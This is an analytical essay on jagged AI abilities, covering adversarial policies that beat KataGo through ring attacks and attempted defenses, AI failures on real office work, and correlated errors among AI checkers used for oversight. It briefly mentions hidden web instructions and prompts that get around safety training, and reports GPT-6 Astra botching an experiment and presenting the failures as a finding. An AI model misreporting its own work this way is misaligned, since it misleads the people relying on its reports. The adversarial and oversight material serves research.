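All these comparisons face the objection that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) argues that using human categories for language models is like measuring a river's athleticism by its speed. People have a small working memory and gradually forget things, whereas a model can look back at every word of its prompt. People and models may therefore reach the same answer in such different ways that matching scores mean nothing.

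Reddy's experiment doesn't establish this. It compares two ways of marking the same answers, one that requires an exact match and one in which another AI model judges whether the main idea is right. The two often disagree, which Reddy takes as evidence that the human framework has failed. But under the printed instructions, the judge would give full marks to wrong answers as well as right ones. Reddy also gives an example in which a long, correct answer about the capital of France fails the exact match, although every model passes the exact match on all knowledge questions in the results. Faulty marking would explain such results at least as well as the idea that AI models have alien minds.

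A better reason for concern, raised by Prunty and colleagues, is that psychologists' tests are short and models have probably seen many of them, or close copies, during training. A model may recognize the Sally-Anne story, a standard test of reasoning about false beliefs, without being able to work out what a real colleague believes. People who design tests for humans also assume that the person taking them has the ordinary abilities of an adult. A law exam, for example, doesn't check whether the student will remember a client's name the next day, which examiners can take for granted in a person but not in a model.

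Models may also use different abilities than people do for the same job. Human programmers rely heavily on planning, but Prunty and colleagues suggest that AI systems often write code by matching patterns instead. If so, a model with a low planning score could still program well, and a high programming score wouldn't be good evidence that a model can plan an office move.

This objection matters less for claims about performance on particular tasks than for claims about an underlying ability, such as "fluid intelligence", that should carry over to tasks nobody has tested. To find out whether a model answers chemistry questions better than chemists do, a tester needs fresh questions and fair marking, but no theory of how the model gets its answers. The same goes for remembering yesterday's conversation or solving a new puzzle. Most of the objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that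 models lead on some tests and trail on others.

Those claims need evidence that scores on one set of tasks predict results on another, and Zhou and colleagues provide some. They trained a simple program to predict from the demand ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure fell to 81 percent for kinds of task left out of the program's training, and to 75 percent when whole benchmarks were left out.

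So categories that make sense to people can predict what models do, though less well on less familiar tasks. This doesn't prove that the human list is the right one. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed, two of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because they think these reveal little about a machine. The ADeLe Team adds that the initial choice of categories matters less than checking which ones predict a given model's results.

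Memorized answers are easier to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions slightly or replacing them with similar ones, since a model that has only memorized the originals should then do worse. But small changes test only questions close to those a tester has already thought of, so a model can pass all of them and still fail badly on something no tester would think to ask.

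## Weaknesses that opponents found in superhuman Go programs

A program can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that ordinary play doesn't reveal. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. The player who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

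KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is a free Go program that easily beats professionals. Its neural network takes in a board position and gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these to search ahead through likely moves and replies. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to those the search produced, and its estimates of who would win came closer to the actual results.

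Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program for the sole purpose of beating KataGo:

1. The opponent's network starts with random settings and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. When the opponent searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Training uses only the opponent's moves, so the opponent learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
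4. The first games are against an early, weak version of KataGo that doesn't search. Once the opponent wins often enough, the researchers switch to stronger versions and then to more search.

The first opponent won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this opponent got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules that computers use. With a simple rule against early passing, KataGo won all of their next 1,000 games.

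The researchers then trained a new opponent against the patched program. This opponent won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Using only 600 visits, the opponent also won 72 percent of 50 games against an unpatched KataGo with ten million visits. KataGo needs more than an hour per move to make that many visits on a good home computer.

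The new opponent wins by building a small group that KataGo surrounds with a large ring of stones, and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

### A champion that loses to a novice

The opponent that beats KataGo is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. So the opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the opponent. This means strength at Go is not transitive, because A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Language models also ranked in circles when their wins were counted across several measures, but here the circle appears with only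 one measure, winning at Go.

The Elo system, which gives each player a single rating, can't describe such a circle. It predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The new opponent won 97.3 percent of games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, which implies a lead of about 620 Elo points. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, cites the researchers' estimate that KataGo with only 512 visits is more than 500 points above the best human. Adding the two leads would put the opponent at least 1,100 points above the best human, who would be expected to win less than one game in 500 against it.

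People can also use the opponent's plan. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied its game records and then played without computer help. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked version of KataGo. In the other game he captured the ring, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving KataGo nine stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any opponent.

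Players had used KataGo as a practice partner for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. The program that found it had played over a million games against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. People already had the ability they needed, since even amateurs can tell when a ring is in danger, but they didn't know that KataGo lacked this ability.

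### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu thinks that KataGo's network counts liberties in a way that fails on rings. The network is convolutional, so at each step information passes only between neighboring points on the board. It could count the liberties of a long group by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can travel all the way around and start adding the same liberties again. KataGo might then evaluate a ring with 10 liberties as if it had 20, and leave it undefended.

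In the online discussion, Wu said he was over 70 percent confident in the gist of this explanation. He found that KataGo's mistake disappears if he edits the position to break the ring, even if the group inside stays surrounded. Opponents also used rings to beat other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which learned in much the same way.

Wu estimates that large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so KataGo had little to gain from a better method of counting. Their rarity also hid the weakness, since losing every such game would lower KataGo's overall win rate in ordinary play by less than 0.1 percentage points. But an opponent that can bring about a ring in nearly every game can win nearly every time. Wu says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in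 the worst cases".

### Three attempts to fix it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new opponents against each one.

For the first defense, Wu had KataGo start at most a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from positions with rings, beginning in December 2022. For the second, the researchers trained a version of KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained a new opponent against that version, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly, to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness.

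| Defense | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, against the last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race, against a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

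All of these opponents won by using ring-shaped groups of stones. Another opponent used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture immediately. This opponent beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 percent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move, but the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The first two defenses worked against the opponents they were designed to stop. The original ring-building program stopped winning against the retrained KataGo, and the final version from the arms race beat all the earlier opponents in its series. But new opponents won by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and can defend against one version about as easily as another. The networks had been retrained on many rings, but what they learned didn't generalize to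 the new ones.

The defenses also made attacks harder. The separately trained opponent in the table won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against many more attacks might eventually produce a Go program without such weaknesses. Finding attacks was the bottleneck in their arms race, taking 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

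The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that practices only against itself rarely faces unusual demands. They suggest training against a varied population of players or using methods that have worked in the board game Stratego.

### KataGo in 2026

Tseng and colleagues tested no version newer than May 2024, and two accounts from 2026 disagree about whether people can still beat the best programs this way. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in *Go Lives* that the obvious attacks no longer work on KataGo because its developers have trained it on the positions involved. He believes that many other weaknesses remain, but that most are harder for people to understand. The Chinese champion Ke Jie says in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a news report, that people can beat top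 programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones.

Neither man reports a systematic test. Morse may be right about attacks that people can copy from old games, but earlier versions of KataGo also resisted the old attacks and then lost to newly trained opponents.

An exhibition match in July 2026 gives a better idea of KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started each of three games with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Morse says that Shin didn't use the ring attack. The conditions also favored Shin, who had five hours per game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report.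 By contrast, Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone advantage.

### Whether the failures show a missing concept

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about strange intelligence implies that such failures are blind spots and don't disprove high ability. They cite a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that image-recognition programs that mislabel a doctored picture are often responding consistently to real patterns in the data that people can't see.

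Others think that such mistakes reveal a lack of understanding. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing fake front. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus wonders whether AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, really understood Go or relied on huge amounts of data. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, Stuart Russell, who worked on the attack on KataGo, suggested that the flaw may point to a fundamental defect in deep learning.

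Go is a good test of these views because the concept is simple. A beginner learns to count liberties in the first lesson, and the rule is the same for a ring as for a straight line. If Wu is right, KataGo learned a different rule that gives the same answer in more than 99.9 percent of games. The repeated failures on new rings fit this explanation well, because changing the size of the ring shouldn't have made much difference if KataGo had learned the general rule from its extra practice.

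The critics are probably right that KataGo lacks a concept that amateurs have. But its skill is still real, since it couldn't otherwise beat professionals in ordinary games. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion therefore still holds, although "blind spot" may suggest a smaller and more easily fixed weakness than the one the researchers found.

It is also unclear how people would do in the same test, because nobody can make a fixed copy of Shin Jin-seo and play a million games against it to look for his mistakes. But a person who lost to a ring would probably watch for rings in the next game, while KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it.

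### How far the result applies beyond Go

Some features of Go make an attack unusually easy. The rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and an attacker with a copy of the program can play as many games against it as computing power allows. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be more vulnerable than other AI systems.

Other features should make Go easier to defend. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can type almost anything. KataGo also has a far larger lead over people than most AI systems have in their fields. Adam Gleave, who led the research, told Scientific American that if researchers can't fix the problem in Go, they are unlikely to soon fix similar ones in chatbots, such as prompts that get around safety training. His warning is reasonable, but the Go experiments can't show how common such weaknesses are in chatbots,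 which learn from different data and in different ways.

The company behind a chatbot can limit how often people use it, watch for attacks and retrain it. These precautions might not be enough if attackers can practice on a similar system. The opponent trained only against KataGo won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, and Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero. Similarly, an attacker could look for weaknesses in a model that anyone can download, then try them on a private one.

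The danger from a rare weakness also depends on whether anyone is trying to trigger it. A program that reads medical scans might fail on one patient in ten thousand, and its failures stay rare because diseases don't adapt to the program. If a program that screens bank transfers for fraud has an equally rare weakness, a criminal who discovers it can make every fraudulent transfer look like the ones the program misses.

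## Where AI falls short at real work and how fast the gaps close

KataGo's weakness stayed hidden until an opponent looked for it, but ordinary work can also expose an AI system's weaknesses. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found this in the 2023 experiment that gave the "jagged frontier" its name. They randomly assigned 758 people from Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

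About half of the consultants did 18 short tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as thinking up new products. Those who used GPT-4 finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated over 40 percent higher. The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI chose correctly, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4.

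The consultants had the same kinds of access to GPT-4 on both sets of tasks, so the difference in results must come largely from the tasks. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) instead cites this drop as evidence that how people and AI work together determines whether AI helps or harms. Many of the consultants evidently couldn't tell that the brand question was beyond GPT-4, or they would have ignored its advice. A current model might well notice the details in the interviews.

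### Famous proofs and rejected office work

AI can now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the result. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent for the model of that name.

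Office work has stayed difficult for AI for longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

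In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI scored the AI models' work against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier requirements, so 65 percent doesn't mean AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

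Epoch AI published another round in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

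These results are more consistent with the mathematical ones than they seem. A mathematician can run a model many times and keep only a proof that a computer program accepts. Epoch AI allowed one attempt, and no program can check whether a chart is too cluttered. Tasks are also dropped from the test as models master them, so the results will keep showing failures on the tasks that remain. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

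The remaining mistakes are becoming harder to notice. The Decoder describes a benchmark of 91 office tasks, of which the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3 percent. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person would find only by combining several documents.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate, as something fun, a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major factual errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it never identified one on its own.

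Somebody therefore has to review the work, which takes time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees still got more done than before, but their attention had become the bottleneck.

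### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance jobs, such as architectural drawings, video production and data analysis. Austin County News Online reports that it includes 240 projects, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth $140,000. That averages about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project.

An AI agent gets the same job, and human judges compare its work with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the agent's work at least as good. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5 percent, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.8 percent (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Some of the failures were crude, such as corrupt or empty files and missing parts of the job (Tech Brew,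 2025).

HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the best agents were still below 5 percent after six months. Then the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best rate had doubled about every three months on average, but it can double only once more, which would take it past 80 percent.

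Arithmetic may explain part of the sudden rise. Suppose a job has ten independent requirements and the client accepts it only if the agent meets all ten. An agent that meets each requirement 69 percent of the time will complete about 2.5 percent of such jobs (0.69^10). At 92 percent per requirement, it will complete 43 percent. Steady improvement on individual requirements can therefore barely raise the number of completed jobs at first, then raise it sharply. Some of the increase up to Fable 5 also came from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long job.

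By the same arithmetic, Fable 5.2 can score 82 percent in Epoch AI's evaluation without passing a single task, because the score is the average share of requirements met. The Remote Labor Index counts whole jobs instead. The jobs also differ, since a freelancer usually gets a written brief and the necessary files, while an employee has to work out much of what the employer wants.

### Why some work is harder for AI

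Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave several reasons for AI's uneven abilities in a talk in October 2025. One is that reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, which mathematics and programming provide. Her example of a task without one is planning a child's summer, which involves comparing camps of different lengths, reading reviews and considering which camps the child's friends have already signed up for. There is no obvious way to score such a plan automatically, even though making it isn't intellectually demanding.

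Siddique finds the same difficulty in safety engineering. If a robot's arm moves unexpectedly, the problem is minor in a supervised factory but critical in the home of someone with dementia, so the right rating depends on the setting. Five experienced engineers may also analyze the same system in five different ways, and nobody can confirm that a list of hazards is complete until the robot is in use.

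Whether answers can be checked automatically explains much of the unevenness in AI's abilities, including why models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments in Epoch AI's October test. It can't explain all of it, because agents also improved greatly on an index full of projects that nobody can mark automatically, such as videos and building designs. The leading models also differ from one another on tasks with easily checked answers. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in programming, which suggests that companies' choices matter too.

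Toner also names missing context as a cause. A programmer can paste a codebase into a prompt, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants relies on much that nobody has written down. She has to know which guidance is out of date, who can approve an exception, and whether to call that person or send an email. Lacking such context would keep an AI system out of many jobs even if its reasoning were excellent. It explains less of the failure at Epoch AI, where the models had about the same context as a new employee, though a new employee could have asked questions.

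AI systems can also fall short when people try to make them fail. A scientist using an AI assistant wants the experiment to work, but a system that deals with the public may encounter people who hide instructions in a web page to take control of it. In military use, an enemy has every reason to look for such tricks. As with KataGo, success in cooperative use is a poor guide to how a system will perform against an adversary.

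AI has an obvious gap in physical work, which also affects jobs that people do mostly at a desk. An event planner can book a venue online but will plan better after walking around it. In science, robots can already mix some materials and measure their properties. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds out why they don't quite work and builds new ones. A human adviser could help him by video call, but Toner doubts that an AI system without decades of hands-on experience would be as good.

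In One Useful Thing, Mollick attributes AI's shortcomings at real work mainly to a lack of lasting memory. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarizes a test from July 2026 in which leading models played the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times, scored far below expert players and didn't improve with practice. Their failure to improve is stronger evidence for Mollick's explanation than a low score on a first attempt would be. However, OpenAI reports a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. A model may therefore be very good at working out something new but still fail to build on it over many sessions.

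In *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault and his co-authors Griffiths and Escola put more weight on weak self-monitoring. They asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practicing chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions. In a longer session, one model had already loaded a chess program that could have checked the positions, but it kept repeating its failed approach despite feedback.

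Self-monitoring matters most in long tasks because small risks add up. A worker who gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). If the same worker notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the success rate rises to about 90 percent.

Mineault and colleagues looked for this effect in tests of software tasks. They compared the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time with the length it completes half the time. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, the first length is 0.32 times the second, because log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32. The ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so Mineault and colleagues conclude that people recover from mistakes better than models do.

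The difference may also arise because the human figure pools many people. A mixture of strong and weak workers would show a slow decline even if nobody corrected a mistake, because the weak ones fail even at short tasks while the strong ones keep succeeding at long ones. The ratio doesn't measure how well each side does overall. Anthropic's Mythos completed half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, while the people in the comparison completed only about 20 percent of tasks that long. If both curves continued the same way, people wouldn't overtake Mythos until tasks took roughly 200 hours.

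### Whether the unevenness will last

AI can catch up with people in an ability and still be uneven, as Gemini 3 Pro's two scores showed, and it can even become more uneven. For example, a model might be 3 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1 below it in planning, while its successor is 6 above in mathematics and 1 above in planning. The successor would have overtaken the average person in planning, but the difference between its two abilities would be 5 standard deviations, up from 4.

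Toner expects unevenness to continue, and she says this is compatible with AI eventually becoming better than people at most or all things. She argues that the order in which AI gains abilities matters because people have to live through the years before then. A gap that closes fast, as on the Remote Labor Index, doesn't refute her view, but it is a reason to doubt that people will keep a particular kind of work just because AI is weak at it now.

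Gaps that hold back more of what AI can do may close faster. Mollick calls such a gap a "reverse salient", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the one problem that holds up a whole technology. AI companies concentrate on these problems, and solving one can make several abilities usable at once. For a long time, for example, language models summarized books well but made dull slides, because they had to write code to produce each slide. AI presentations suddenly improved when Google's image generator became good enough to draw a whole slide with readable text.

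Even a small weakness in an AI system can mean that a job still needs a person until someone fixes the weakness. Mollick cites a study in which GPT-4.1 helped to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical research, in two days instead of about 12 years of human work. The model couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data. This caused less than 1 percent of the errors, but the process still needed a human expert because of it. Other delays don't depend on AI's abilities. For example, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still have to wait for patients to respond to treatment.

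Some people expect AI to close the gaps by automating AI research and repairing its own weaknesses, which is plausible for weaknesses that a program can measure. But research also involves choosing good experiments and interpreting the results, and models did badly at this in Epoch AI's tests. They would have to improve at this work before they could use automated research to close the remaining gaps. Phil Trammell argues in an essay for Epoch AI that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well they can divide up their work and recombine it. That limit would slow progress but not stop it.

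Targeted training may be a less dramatic way to close the gaps. Mineault and colleagues want to record how people think as well as what they produce, by tracking their eyes, asking them to think aloud and measuring their brain activity. They would start with about 500 hours of such data. This is only a proposal so far, and they accept that ordinary AI research may solve the problem first. Testing for neglected abilities may be a cheaper first step. Mineault and colleagues surveyed 37 benchmarks that companies used to present three models in late 2025, and only two clearly tested abilities that AI researchers had rarely explored, such as adapting to new rules or understanding what a customer wants. Companies therefore had little reason to notice when their models lacked these abilities.

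A gap between AI and people can close at one level of difficulty and stay open at another. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of attempts at its basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model wins 20 percent, compared with an estimated 85 percent for top human players. That lead could disappear just as quickly, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab forecasts that models will be ahead of people on three broad scales by about 2028. Any plan that relies on a lasting gap, including a safety plan, needs a reason to expect that particular gap to last.

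The strongest reason to expect AI's abilities to remain uneven may be economic. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks, and they expect AI's effects to become more concentrated in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. If the best customers are in those fields, companies will spend the most on improving the abilities those fields need. AI might then take years longer than necessary to surpass people at planning a child's summer, because nobody had paid for the training.

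## Whether a mix of different abilities makes errors easier to catch

If AI systems continue to have different strengths and weaknesses, one may catch a mistake that another makes. How often this happens depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

Suppose two checkers inspect a design and each misses 10 percent of its faults. If their misses are independent, the second checker overlooks a tenth of what the first one overlooked, so only 1 percent of faults get past both. If they overlook exactly the same faults, 10 percent get past both and the second checker is a waste of money. The error correlation, c, measures how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same items, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). For these two checkers:

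share of faults that both miss = 0.01 + 0.09c

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured an error correlation of 0.41 between people and AI models, and 0.60 between two AI models. If each checker misses 10 percent of faults, a person and an AI model would both miss 4.7 percent, and two AI models would both miss 6.4 percent. A second checker still helps in both cases, but much less than one whose errors were independent, which would lower the figure to 1 percent.

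Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from the correlation. Switching to a checker who thinks differently can therefore increase the overlap if the new checker is also less accurate. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same 4.2 percent of faults. Replacing one with a less similar checker, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, cuts this to 3.3 percent. But if the new checker misses 15 percent of faults, the overlap is 4.3 percent, slightly more than with the original pair.

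Averaging numerical estimates follows a different rule, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published for neural networks in 1995:

group's squared error = members' average squared error − spread of the members' estimates

Suppose two people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram crate. One guesses 92 and the other 112, so their squared errors are 64 and 144, which average 104. The average of their guesses is 102, so the group's squared error is 4. Each guess is 10 away from 102, so the spread, measured as the average squared distance from 102, is 100. Subtracting the spread from the average individual squared error gives the group's squared error (104 − 100 = 4).

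This rule is exact, but it doesn't mean that more spread always makes a group more accurate. If the first person had guessed 72, the spread would have risen to 400, but the group's squared error would also have risen, from 4 to 64. The rule guarantees only that the group's squared error is no larger than the average squared error of its members. Complementarity, in which two judges combined do better than the better one alone, is harder to achieve. If one person guesses the correct value of 100 and the other guesses 120, their average of 110 is worse than the first guess.

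### Hong and Page's theorem

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that people often shorten to "diversity trumps ability". It is about searching for the best solution to a problem. Each searcher improves a solution until they get stuck, and then a teammate takes over from there. The main assumptions are:

1. No searcher ever makes a solution worse.
2. No searcher can reach the best solution from every starting point.
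3. For every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve on it.
4. One type of searcher is the best individually, and the pool is so large that it contains many copies of every type.

Under these conditions, a large enough team picked at random will do better than an equally large team of the best individuals.

Suppose a hill has three false summits, A, B and C. Ann gets stuck only at A, while Ben gets stuck at B and C, so Ann is the better climber. If a pool contains thousands of copies of each, the ten best climbers are all copies of Ann, and they never reach the top if they start at A. A random team of ten will almost certainly include both an Ann and a Ben, and such a team always reaches the top.

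The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem shows little more than that the best individuals lose because they are copies of one another, and the random team wins because the assumptions guarantee that someone on it can get past every dead end. She also found a mistake in the published statement, which can be fixed by adding a condition, and argued that the theorem can't support conclusions about real groups of people. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) defends her criticism against Page's reply. It then changes the assumptions to compare ability and diversity more fairly, and proves the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity.

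Thompson is right about how little the theorem proves, but real teams can work as it describes. Whether they do depends mostly on whether the third assumption holds. *Great minds think different*, an article about gene editing, cites Hong and Page and then quotes the writer William Buckley's quip that he would rather be governed by the first 400 people in the Boston telephone directory than by Harvard's faculty. The theorem doesn't support Buckley, since those 400 people might not include anyone who can improve on a given bad policy. The theorem also assumes that a team can recognize a better solution when someone proposes one.

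*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity, and ability matters more when it works on hard technical problems. This makes sense because averaging estimates cancels out errors in opposite directions, but a proof still requires someone who can do it, however large the group is.

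### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most versions agreed on. This works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple, imaginary antimissile system, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

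Six versions of the program never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as we would expect if the versions failed independently. In a few cases, eight versions failed at once.

People who work separately can still make errors on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose two checkers each miss 5 percent of easy faults and 55 percent of hard ones, and one fault in ten is hard. Each misses 10 percent overall. Even if their misses are independent among the easy faults and among the hard ones, they will miss the same 3.25 percent of all faults, rather than the 1 percent expected if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.25.

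### Shared errors among language models

Language models have more in common than the students' programs did, because companies train them in similar ways on much of the same text. Go programs that had learned in similar ways also shared a vulnerability to ring attacks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where every question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so not all of this agreement means that the models think alike. Shared wrong answers are especially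 hard to catch, because the user sees no disagreement that would reveal a problem.

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

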